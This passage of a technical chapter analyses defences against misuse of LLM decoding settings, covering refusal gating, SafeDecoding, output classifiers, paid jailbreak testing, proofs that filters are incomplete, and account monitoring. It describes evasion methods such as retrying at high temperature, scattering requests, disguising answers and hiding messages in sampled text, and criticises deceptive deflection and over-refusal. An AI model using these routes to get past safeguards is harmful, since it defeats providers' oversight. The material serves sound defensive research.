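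A model that deflects requests instead of openly refusing them can mislead people whose intentions it misjudges. A novelist or a museum's security consultant might ask how thieves work and get a list of alarm systems, with no sign that the model had left anything out. After an open refusal, they could explain themselves or look elsewhere. Deflection could also mislead safety testers, because a search for refusal phrases would count it as compliance.

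The study's figures suggest that most harmful prompts would still get a refusal if users left the settings alone. Without the attack, the trained models used refusal language in 98.0% of answers to harmful prompts for Llama 2, 92.1% for Mistral and 85.6% for Llama 3.2. Before training, Llama 3.2 had used it in 95.8% of answers, but its rate of harmful answers also fell from 6.2% to zero, so it seems to have learned to deflect some requests it could have refused. The researchers didn't measure how often the models deflect harmless questions on sensitive subjects, where the deception would do most damage.

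A provider could partly answer the objection by having its software add a notice, outside the model's text, that the answer may not address the request as written. Logit bias couldn't suppress that notice. Attackers would learn from the notice that they had failed, but they could usually work that out from the answer.

### Steering the first tokens

In an earlier defence, *SafeDecoding* (2024), the provider runs a second copy of the model, called the expert, that has had extra training in refusing. For the first few tokens of every answer, the software raises the probability of tokens that the expert favours more than the original model does, and lowers the others. The original model then continues alone. On Vicuna, a 2023 model with weak safety training, this cut the success rates of four prompt-based attacks from 88–100% to 0–4%.

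Unlike the gate, this method can add refusals the original model wouldn't have given. Howard and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2.0, steering the first two tokens. Both preserved at least 98% of the model's greedy refusals on every test set, but their effects on other prompts differed greatly.

| Outcome | SafeDecoding | Refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% |
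| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Harmful prompts refused, WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Harmless prompts answered, JailbreakBench | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 70.9% | 91.9% |

SafeDecoding refused many more harmful requests on WildJailbreak, but it also refused two-thirds of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. Those prompts resemble harmful ones, so it would refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests. The comparison may also put SafeDecoding at a slight disadvantage, because the available expert model was made for Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, and the software used only the 20 most likely tokens from each model. Even so, few companies would accept so many refusals of harmless prompts. SafeDecoding also added more time per answer (4.0% compared with 2.3%) and ran the expert model on a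 second graphics processor.

*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check. The method corrects a fixed number of tokens at the start of each answer, regardless of how the drafts divide them. Its safety gains persisted when the researchers varied the temperature.

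### Models that decide before they answer

Reasoning models offer another possibility because they can judge a request before they answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) introduces PreSafe, a training method that makes a model decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. The researchers tested PreSafe on two small models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, at different temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

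Attacks still succeeded more often as sampling became more random. Temperature had the largest effect, and attack success on WildJailbreak rose sharply above 0.8. Top-p and top-k mattered less, although very high values also weakened the models. Deciding early whether to refuse therefore doesn't by itself make a refusal independent of the settings, because the model still has to sample the tokens that follow.

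*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent and then write an explicit decision before it replies. The changes from this training are spread over the assessment and peak near the decision, not in the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe accordingly, so an unlucky random choice at that one token could still undo the assessment. A provider hosting such a model could always pick the most probable decision and apply the user's temperature setting only to the reply.

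### What each method asks of the provider

Some of these methods live in the weights and others in the software around the model, which determines who can use them.

| Method | What the provider must control | Settings tested | Attackers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-gated decoding | Serving software | Temperature up to 2.0 | None; plain harmful prompts |
| Training on recovered answers | Training | Temperature, top-p, top-k, prefill | Existing attacks, then longer prefills |
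| Reset token | Training, serving software and logit bias | Temperature of 1, prefill | Existing attacks and one aimed at resets |
| Strategic Deflection | Training | Forced opening with refusal words suppressed | One attack, not adapted to deflection |
| SafeDecoding | Serving software and a second model | Temperature up to 2.0 | Existing prompt attacks |

Two of the defences, training on recovered answers and Strategic Deflection, would also protect a downloadable model, at least until somebody fine-tunes it. The other three need software that the model's user could leave out. A hosted provider can use any of the five and could combine them. For example, a gate would return the model's refusals at high temperatures, while deeper training would cover prompts the gate missed. None of the studies measured such a combination.

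The last column matters, since a defence can look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it. A user who knew about refusal-gated decoding might word a request so that the refusal began in an unfamiliar way. The gate would then let the prompt through to ordinary sampling, which is no worse than having no gate. A user who knew about Strategic Deflection might notice the change of subject and press for an answer to the original request.

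Only Zhang, Chi and colleagues built an attack to defeat their own defence. The attack had access to the model's weights and up to an hour of computing time per prompt, and it searched for text that would both draw out a harmful answer and prevent a reset. It succeeded on 27.5% of prompts for Gemma and 21.0% for Llama, compared with 82.0% and 73.0% for the versions without resets. AutoDAN, an existing attack not designed with resets in mind, did better, at 60.0% and 37.0%. It writes long prompts in the style of handmade jailbreaks, and the researchers suspect these worked because they were unlike anything in the models' training.

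## Can an output classifier catch what gets through?

An output classifier can stop most harmful answers, and it checks the text regardless of the settings that produced it. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), in which classifiers on the prompt and the answer together cut the success rate of a large set of attacks from 86% to under 5%. Those attacks relied on the wording of the prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about misuse of temperature or logit bias.

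### Judging the text, whatever produced it

A classifier scores the words of an answer, sometimes together with the prompt, and doesn't use the temperature as an input. The user's settings don't change how the classifier runs either, because even when it is a language model, the provider runs it separately and reads a score from it instead of sampling text.

Settings can still change how often the classifier fails, because they change which answers the model writes. Suppose that $c(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ and that the provider blocks every score above a threshold $\theta$. The share of harmful answers that the classifier misses at temperature $T$ is

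$$m(T) = \frac{\sum_{y \in H,\ c(y) \le \theta} P_T(y)}{\sum_{y \in H} P_T(y)}$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful answers and $P_T(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ at that temperature. The scores stay fixed, but the probabilities don't. If high temperatures make oddly worded answers more common and the classifier judges those less well, $m(T)$ rises.

A check on the prompt doesn't depend on the decoding settings, but it can't use what the model wrote. Howard and colleagues tried prompt classifiers as an alternative to their refusal gate. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the software returned the greedy answer; otherwise it sampled with the user's settings. Shieldstral, a public classifier with 3 billion parameters, preserved about as many refusals as the gate. But it also flagged between 40% and 53% of the JailbreakBench prompts that the models answered under greedy decoding,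 while the gate flagged at most 1.3%. Many of those prompts are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and a check on the prompt alone has the most trouble with these.

### Checking at the end or along the way

A provider can check the whole answer before showing any of it to the user. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, the user waits five seconds for a 500-token answer, plus the classifier's running time.

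With a streaming check, the classifier scores the text as it grows. The user sees the first words immediately, but some harmful text may appear before the classifier stops the output. If the score crosses the threshold at token 200, the user has already seen up to two seconds of output. A provider could compromise by holding back the latest 50 tokens, which would delay the text by half a second.

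Checks on the prompt can avoid most of the delay in another way, by running while the model generates its answer. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts both at the same time and withholds the answer until the check has finished. If the check takes two seconds and the answer takes five, the user waits five seconds instead of seven.

Sharma and colleagues estimated how often a streaming check lets out harmful content before it stops an answer. They ran 10,000 attacks and cut each answer off at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it. A model compared the shortened answers with answers from an unrestricted model and classified only 117 (1.17% of the attacks) as still harmful. The system didn't block a further 3.3% of attacks at all.

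A fault in the surrounding software can matter more than the classifier. During one of Anthropic's tests, a participant seemed to have bypassed the whole system. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to an error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

Claude models have used streaming classifiers since Claude 4, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The company tells developers to discard the partial answer when a classifier stops the output. This keeps honest developers from showing customers half an answer, but someone misusing the model can keep the text.

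### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include obtaining restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include the chemistry of cooking and of household cleaners. Without a list of harmless topics, a classifier tends to flag the whole subject.

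They then produced the training data in stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, wrote requests covering every topic on both lists, and then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other software varied these examples by translating and rephrasing them and by adding known methods of getting past refusals.
3. A model invented further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
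4. The researchers added ordinary requests and answers from contractors, so that the classifiers would also see plenty of harmless text.

They used this data to train two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model. The other reads only the answer and produces a new score after every token. Its training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[-y \log p_t - (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

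where $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $p_t$ is the estimated probability of harm after $t$ tokens, and $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, weighted by a constant $\lambda$. The classifier therefore learns to predict, from an unfinished answer, whether the whole will be harmful.

Late in training, $p_t$ becomes the highest score so far instead of the current one. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 for three tokens become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. This matches how the system works in use, where a low score on the third token can't undo a stop at the second.

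### Paying people to break it

To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part, trying to find a single method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a method, called a universal jailbreak, worries Anthropic most because a non-expert would need help with many steps, so one answer would not be enough.

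The researchers offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report succeeded on more than five. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

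This version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past, so we can learn little from the result about filters that a company could actually use.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different protections in place.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
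| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers, so even an unrestricted model gave little harmful detail. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier. The input classifier might stop an even larger share of attacks that misuse decoding parameters, because someone who relies on a high temperature to remove the refusal has less reason to disguise the request.

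A later version, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons, cut successful attacks from 86% to under 5%. The 86% is much higher than the 14% because the researchers used only prompts that had already worked on an unrestricted model. The attacks came from a held-out set of 5,681, built with methods that weren't in the classifiers' training data. The later version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

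Partial success may be worth less to an attacker than it sounds. In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues assume that each step of a technical project succeeds 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the best participant's results are typical, an attacker gets full instructions for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, so a step succeeds with probability

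$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the project falls from 7.7% ($0.95^{50}$) to about 0.0002% ($0.77^{50}$). The researchers warn that real steps aren't independent and that people can recover from mistakes by asking again, so the true reduction would be smaller.

### Misses and false alarms

The difference between refusing 44% of traffic and refusing an extra 0.38% comes partly from better training and partly from the threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Harmless answers vastly outnumber harmful ones on a public service, so even a tiny error rate affects many people. For example, if a service gave a million answers and 1,000 were harmful, the other 999,000 would be harmless answers that the classifier could wrongly block.

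| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful answers missed | 1% | 10% |
| Share of harmless answers blocked | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless answers blocked | 9,990 | about 500 |

Raising the threshold avoids blocking answers to about 9,500 innocent users but lets through 90 more harmful answers. Even at the higher threshold, more than a third of the blocked answers are harmless.

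Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, such as at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most attacks within those limits. The extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so people who often ask about it would be refused more than the average suggests.

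### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the prompt looked innocent. They could also have the model disguise its answer in wording that made sense only alongside the prompt, so a classifier that read only the answer couldn't interpret it.

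Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but used about 50% more compute. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, which reads every exchange and passes on only those it flags. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the large one uses 3 and the small one passes on 10% of exchanges, the average is $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$ units instead of 3. The small classifier can be allowed many false alarms because a flag sends the exchange to the large classifier rather than causing a refusal.

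The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

A probe that scores unfinished answers is awkward to train. Two answers can share a harmless opening and then diverge, one into harm. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, although the opening itself is innocent. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over the last $M = 16$ tokens and then weight each position in the loss by how harmful it looks:

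$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k} \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The averaging prevents one strange token from stopping an answer. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10, the average is about −3.1, which still counts as harmless. The weighting keeps the harmless opening from having much effect on the probe's score. The researchers used $\tau = 1$. With that value and two positions whose averages are −4 and 2, the first gets 0.25% of the weight and the second gets the rest.

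In the finished system, the probe scores every answer. When its score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The table compares the systems that Anthropic tested with paid attacks. An attack counts as a serious flaw if, on more than five of eight questions, it drew out at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model gives.

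| System | Relative cost | Attack queries | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs less computation. Its gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious flaws. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 serious flaws on average, but would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is also uncertain because the systems guarded different models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The stronger evidence may be that no one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.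 Participants in the programme didn't find one for the system with a small and a large classifier either, but experts outside the programme later did, with much effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, with the 0.38% in the 2025 study. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture.

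### When the model and the classifier fail together

A classifier protects best when it catches the answers that the model should have refused. Suppose that a model slips and gives a harmful answer to 8% of harmful requests. Suppose also that, if the model answered every harmful request, the classifier would miss the answers to 5% of them. The share of requests that get past both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{slip}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{slip})$$

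If the model's failures and the classifier's are independent, the classifier misses 5% of the model's harmful answers, and $0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.004$, or 0.4%, of harmful requests get through. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 80, and four of those answers reach the user. But the model and the classifier may fail on the same requests. In the worst case, the 80 include all 50 requests whose answers the classifier would miss, and 5% of harmful requests get through. The classifier then misses 50 of the model's 80 harmful answers, or 62.5%, although its published miss rate is still 5%.

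Clever wording tends to make the model and the classifier fail on the same requests, because wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the classifier. Failures caused by a high temperature are probably different, because they happen by chance and can occur on plainly worded requests that are easy to classify. If so, the true figure for temperature misuse would be closer to 0.4% than to 5%, though this is inferred rather than measured.

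Providers can also choose layers that fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. They found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

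Repeated attempts weaken this protection, as they do with refusals. If each attempt at a request has an independent 0.4% chance of getting past both layers, the chance of at least one success is 3.9% in ten attempts and 33% in 100. Those 100 attempts would also trigger the classifier between seven and eight times on average, giving the provider a record of blocked answers.

### Filters on current models

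Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 has the same classifier categories as Fable 5.1. When a classifier stops an answer, the interface reports the category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories as follows.

| Category | What the classifier looks for | Charge if it blocks before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Help with malware or with exploiting security flaws | No |
| Biology | Help with dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
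| Frontier AI development | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction | Requests to print the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| General harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic bills for early blocks in the categories where it measures few false alarms, to make large-scale attempts to get around the filters more expensive. All blocked requests count towards a customer's usage limits.

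A filter that raises few false alarms can still cause considerable inconvenience. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the filters on Fable 5 and 5.1 as intentionally broad and doesn't recommend those models for professional biology research. The filters block a large share of questions about subjects with both good and bad uses, such as virology and drug design. Blocking a researcher who works on these subjects presumably doesn't count as a false alarm, because the filter did what Anthropic intended.

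Anthropic reduces the effect of false alarms by passing blocked requests to a less capable model. Its apps redirect most biology questions from Fable 5 and 5.1 to Claude Opus 5 and most questions about attacking computer systems to Opus 4.8, with a visible notice. Both Opus models are also permitted substitutes for Fable 5.2, but developers who use the API have to turn the feature on. A false alarm then gives the user a lower-quality answer instead of no answer, so the provider can set a lower threshold for blocking. Organisations with special approval may get looser filters, and Claude Mythos 5 launched without the Fable 5 classifiers, according to Anthropic.

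If the classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the substitute model continues from the text so far. If the answer isn't streamed, the substitute starts afresh. Continuing from partial text resembles a prefill, which Anthropic no longer accepts from users of its newest models. Older models were more likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun. Opus has its own safety systems, which may well catch such cases.

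Anthropic didn't always tell users that a filter had acted. According to Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, the company had planned to make Fable less effective at certain AI-development tasks without telling users. After an outcry, it apologised and switched to the visible hand-over it already used for biology and cybersecurity. The objection was much the same as the one to Strategic Deflection in the previous chapter.

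According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages. The first filter checks only whether a conversation is on a given topic, such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then judges the conversations that are. Google Cloud deletes the text of a blocked answer (see the chapter on blacklists).

### Answers written at unusual settings

Howard and colleagues came closest to testing classifiers on text from unusual decoding settings, though this was not their main aim. They used three public classifiers, WildGuard, Shieldstral and Qwen3Guard, to label answers sampled at temperatures up to 2.0, and checked the classifiers' majority vote on refusals against human labels.

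But that check concerned whether the model had refused, not whether the answer was harmful. The classifiers also labelled finished answers for research rather than blocking them. The results therefore can't show whether $m(T)$ rises with temperature.

An output classifier could do well or badly on text produced by misusing decoding parameters. High temperatures produce unusual wording and sometimes gibberish, and a classifier may have seen little of either in training. Biases against particular tokens could also remove words that a classifier relies on. But Anthropic trained its classifiers on translations, paraphrases and disguised text, which should make them less dependent on standard wording. In the 2025 study, the output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar attacks damaged the model's answers and made them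 look more suspicious.

Decoding settings also can't alter a probe's reading of a given text, because the probe reads activations that the model computes before the software applies any temperature or bias. A probe may even keep working after the model itself is changed. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested probes on models fine-tuned to read and write harmful text in cipher. The probes detected harmful requests with more than 99% accuracy, including requests in ciphers that weren't in their training data. However, those probes read the prompt and not the answer, and the study didn't examine decoding settings.

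### What the proofs rule out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can be complete, however well a company trains it. They start from Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't decide, for every program a model might write, whether it is malicious. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and they accept that it doesn't apply to answers of limited length. They point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

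Their next result covers answers of limited length. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the answer, and the filter doesn't know which code the user has in mind.
- A harmful text remains harmful when it is in code.

A filter that reads only the answer must allow everything or nothing. A reversible code can swap some harmful text with a recipe for lemon cake, so the recipe might be the harmful text in disguise. The filter can't rule this out, so it has to block the recipe, and the same argument applies to every other harmless text.

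The proof is about certainty, but a filter can work from likelihood, and almost everyone who receives a cake recipe wanted one. The user would also need to have the harmful text already to set up that particular code. Practical codes have to work on text the user hasn't seen, and their output often looks strange. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply to a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together, and Anthropic's exchange classifier works this way.

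They also argue that a user can get past filters, including these, by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. In the extreme case, a filter permits only two answers, and the user gets one binary digit of a forbidden text from each reply. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 replies. A classifier that sees one conversation at a time can't detect this. But the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and thousands of related requests from one account are conspicuous.

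Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their argument on cryptography. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks for the result of squaring a number $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

With $r = 2$, $n = 33$ and $t = 5$, the solver's five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can replace the exponent $2^5 = 32$ with 12, its remainder after division by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$. The answer is then the remainder of $2^{12} = 4096$ after division by 33, which is again 4. With huge primes and a huge $t$, this shortcut stays fast, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do all the squarings in order.

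In the argument about prompts, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes time to solve, then hides the puzzle in innocent-looking text. A powerful model can run long enough to solve it, but a filter that must run much faster than the model can't.

The result for answers is stronger, because it holds even for filters slower than the model. When a model samples text, random numbers decide between plausible tokens. If two continuations each have probability one half, the choice between them can carry one bit of a hidden message. An encrypted message looks random, so a model that used one in place of its random numbers would write text that looks like its ordinary output. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is another that hides messages this way, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the harmful answers from those of the original,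 safe model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

The proof relies heavily on its definition of harm, in which an answer is harmful because of a locked message that would take far longer to open than any practical filter could run. Ball and colleagues interpret this as harm that appears only when someone acts on the answer, as might happen with a complex business plan. They also note that if harm is easy to recognise in the text, an output filter is easy to build. Someone who raises the temperature to get instructions usually wants them to be readable, so a classifier can read them too. The proof also depends on a model built to hide messages, which doesn't describe a model whose refusal fails by chance. Its conclusion that filters can't make a model safe applies to filters outside the model, so it doesn't rule out probes that read the model's activations.

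In practice, disguising a model's answers can also make them less accurate, which the proofs don't account for. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive much worse instructions, although the gap between the two results suggests that better disguises would reduce accuracy less.

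## Can monitoring of parameter use reveal misuse?

Monitoring can reveal misuse that takes many requests, such as sending thousands of copies of one prompt. It is much less useful against someone who needs only a few tries at a high temperature. Unusual settings are also weak evidence of bad intent, because most people who choose them probably have ordinary reasons. Providers have described how they detect harmful content and linked accounts, but no one seems to have published results for a detector that uses decoding parameters.

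### What a provider can record

Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can record the decoding settings as well as the text. These records are more informative when the provider compares them across requests and accounts.

| Record | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p and similar values | Weakening refusals | Creative writing |
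| Logit biases | Suppressing refusals or extracting logits | Sorting messages into fixed categories |
| Many copies or variations of a prompt | Trying until a refusal fails | Testing an app, or combining several answers to a hard problem |
| Retries after a refusal | Trying to overturn the refusal | The model refused a harmless request |
| Payment details, network addresses and timing | One group running many accounts | Colleagues at the same company |

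Retrying a refused prompt with different settings is probably the best evidence of intent, because it links the change in settings to content the model refused. A high temperature alone is no cause for concern, since a developer might raise it to get more varied names for a tea. The provider has more reason to investigate when someone gets a refusal, raises the temperature and sends the same prompt nine more times, although the refusal may have been a mistake.

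Public documents don't make clear which decoding settings providers log. OpenAI's *Your data* says its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and metadata such as classifier outputs. It doesn't mention temperature or logit bias, but its list gives only examples. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the model version and parameters with the input and output. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an investigator couldn't reconstruct what happened from the answer alone.

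Providers have withdrawn the sampling settings from some of the newest models, which leaves less to record. Any rejected values in a log would probably come mostly from outdated software, such as the Drupal sites described earlier.

### Blocking now or reviewing later

Some checks, such as rejecting a high temperature, need only the current request. To limit how often an account does something, the provider has to keep a record of the account's earlier requests. To investigate an account later, the provider usually has to keep the content of those requests as well.

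OWASP recommends rate limits for each user, plus a cap on total use in case attackers spread their requests over several accounts. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about seven days at one request a minute. Angell and colleagues repeated harmful prompts 10,000 times in their tests, which would take about seven days per prompt at that rate. But ten requests would take ten minutes, and at a high temperature ten tries can be enough to get past a refusal.

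Counting similar prompts is more precise than counting all requests. OWASP suggests measuring how alike an account's prompts are over a period, including non-consecutive ones, so that an attacker can't hide similar prompts among unrelated requests. It warns that legitimate testers and researchers can produce the same pattern.

A provider that finds something suspicious can restrict the account instead of banning it. The possible responses OWASP lists include slowing the account down and reducing what it can do. For parameter misuse, the provider could withdraw only logit bias or high temperatures. A developer flagged by mistake would then lose one setting instead of all access.

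Many accounts belong to companies whose own customers write the prompts, so the provider also needs to know which customer sent each one. OpenAI asks developers to send an anonymised identifier for this purpose. Its *How to incorporate a safety identifier* recommends a hash of the customer's username or email address, which is a code that stays the same for each customer but doesn't show who they are. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for Anthropic and Meta.

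The identifiers affect who loses access. Under its cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to certain models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the developer hasn't sent identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access. For suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company blocks the identifier and currently has no way to unblock it. Developers have to stop the blocked person from opening a new account. The system therefore depends on the developer's honesty, since a developer who wanted to misuse the model could invent a new customer for every request.

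### Rationing logit bias

Rate limits work better against attacks that infer hidden facts about a model, because these attacks need many queries. Carlini and colleagues used up to 40 million queries to find the size of the hidden state in one version of gpt-3.5-turbo. At one query a minute, that would take a single account 76 years, though a thousand accounts could do it in 28 days.

Carlini and colleagues also discuss a limit designed for this attack. To measure a hidden state with $h$ entries, an attacker has to learn at least $h$ logits for the same prompt. If the interface returns five logprobs, each query reveals at most five logits. The provider could therefore choose a size $\tilde h$ and allow only

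$$T = \frac{\tilde h}{5}$$

queries with a logit bias for any one prompt. With $\tilde h = 1{,}000$, the limit would be 200 queries. These would reveal at most 1,000 logits, too few to measure a larger hidden state. An interface that returned 20 logprobs would need a limit of 50.

This limit would hardly affect a developer who uses logit bias to sort customer messages, because each message makes a new prompt. An attacker collecting logits couldn't avoid it by rewording the prompt, because the logits have to come from the same prompt. But the limit would do little to protect refusals. If each try had a 2% chance of getting past a refusal, 200 independent tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

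Carlini and colleagues see several problems with the idea. The provider can't base the limit on the model's real size, because anyone who discovered the limit could work out the size. The provider also has to store every user's query history and pool these histories to stop an attacker from dividing the work among many accounts. Pooling creates a privacy risk. For example, a user who reached the limit unexpectedly early would learn that somebody else had been sending the same prompt.

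Alternatively, a provider can let the queries through and look for suspicious patterns in them. Researchers had already proposed such detectors to catch attempts to copy other machine-learning models and inputs altered to fool those models. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade these detectors, so a provider would need a better method.

### Why most flags are wrong

When misuse is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, a problem account monitoring shares with output classifiers. If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts misuse decoding parameters, a detector that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts will flag 90 misusers and 9,999 other accounts.

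| | Misusers | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are correct. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban 111 innocent customers for each misuser. If its staff instead spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, the work would take about 1,680 hours.

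Catching more misusers wouldn't help much. Even if a detector caught all 100, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms to 8.3%.

Evidence from the text can help more. Suppose that a second detector reads the prompts and answers, catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other accounts. By itself, it would flag 80 misusers and about 5,000 other accounts, so 1.6% of its flags would be right. If the provider acts only when both detectors flag an account, and their errors are independent, 72 misusers and about 50 other accounts remain. The same result comes from multiplying the initial odds by the strength of each signal:

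$$\frac{100}{999{,}900} \times \frac{0.9}{0.01} \times \frac{0.8}{0.005} \approx 1.44$$

The provider now flags 122 accounts, and 59% of them belong to misusers. Staff could review all 122 in about 20 hours. However, the provider misses 28 misusers instead of 10.

The two detectors' errors probably aren't independent. A crime novelist may use a high temperature and also write about poisoning, and a safety researcher may deliberately send harmful prompts at many settings. If the second detector also flagged 10% of the innocent accounts that the first had flagged, about 1,000 innocent accounts would be flagged by both, and only 6.7% of the flags would be right. Real figures for either detector could be better or worse, but a provider would need to measure how often both go wrong on the same accounts before letting software issue bans.

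### What the misuse reports describe

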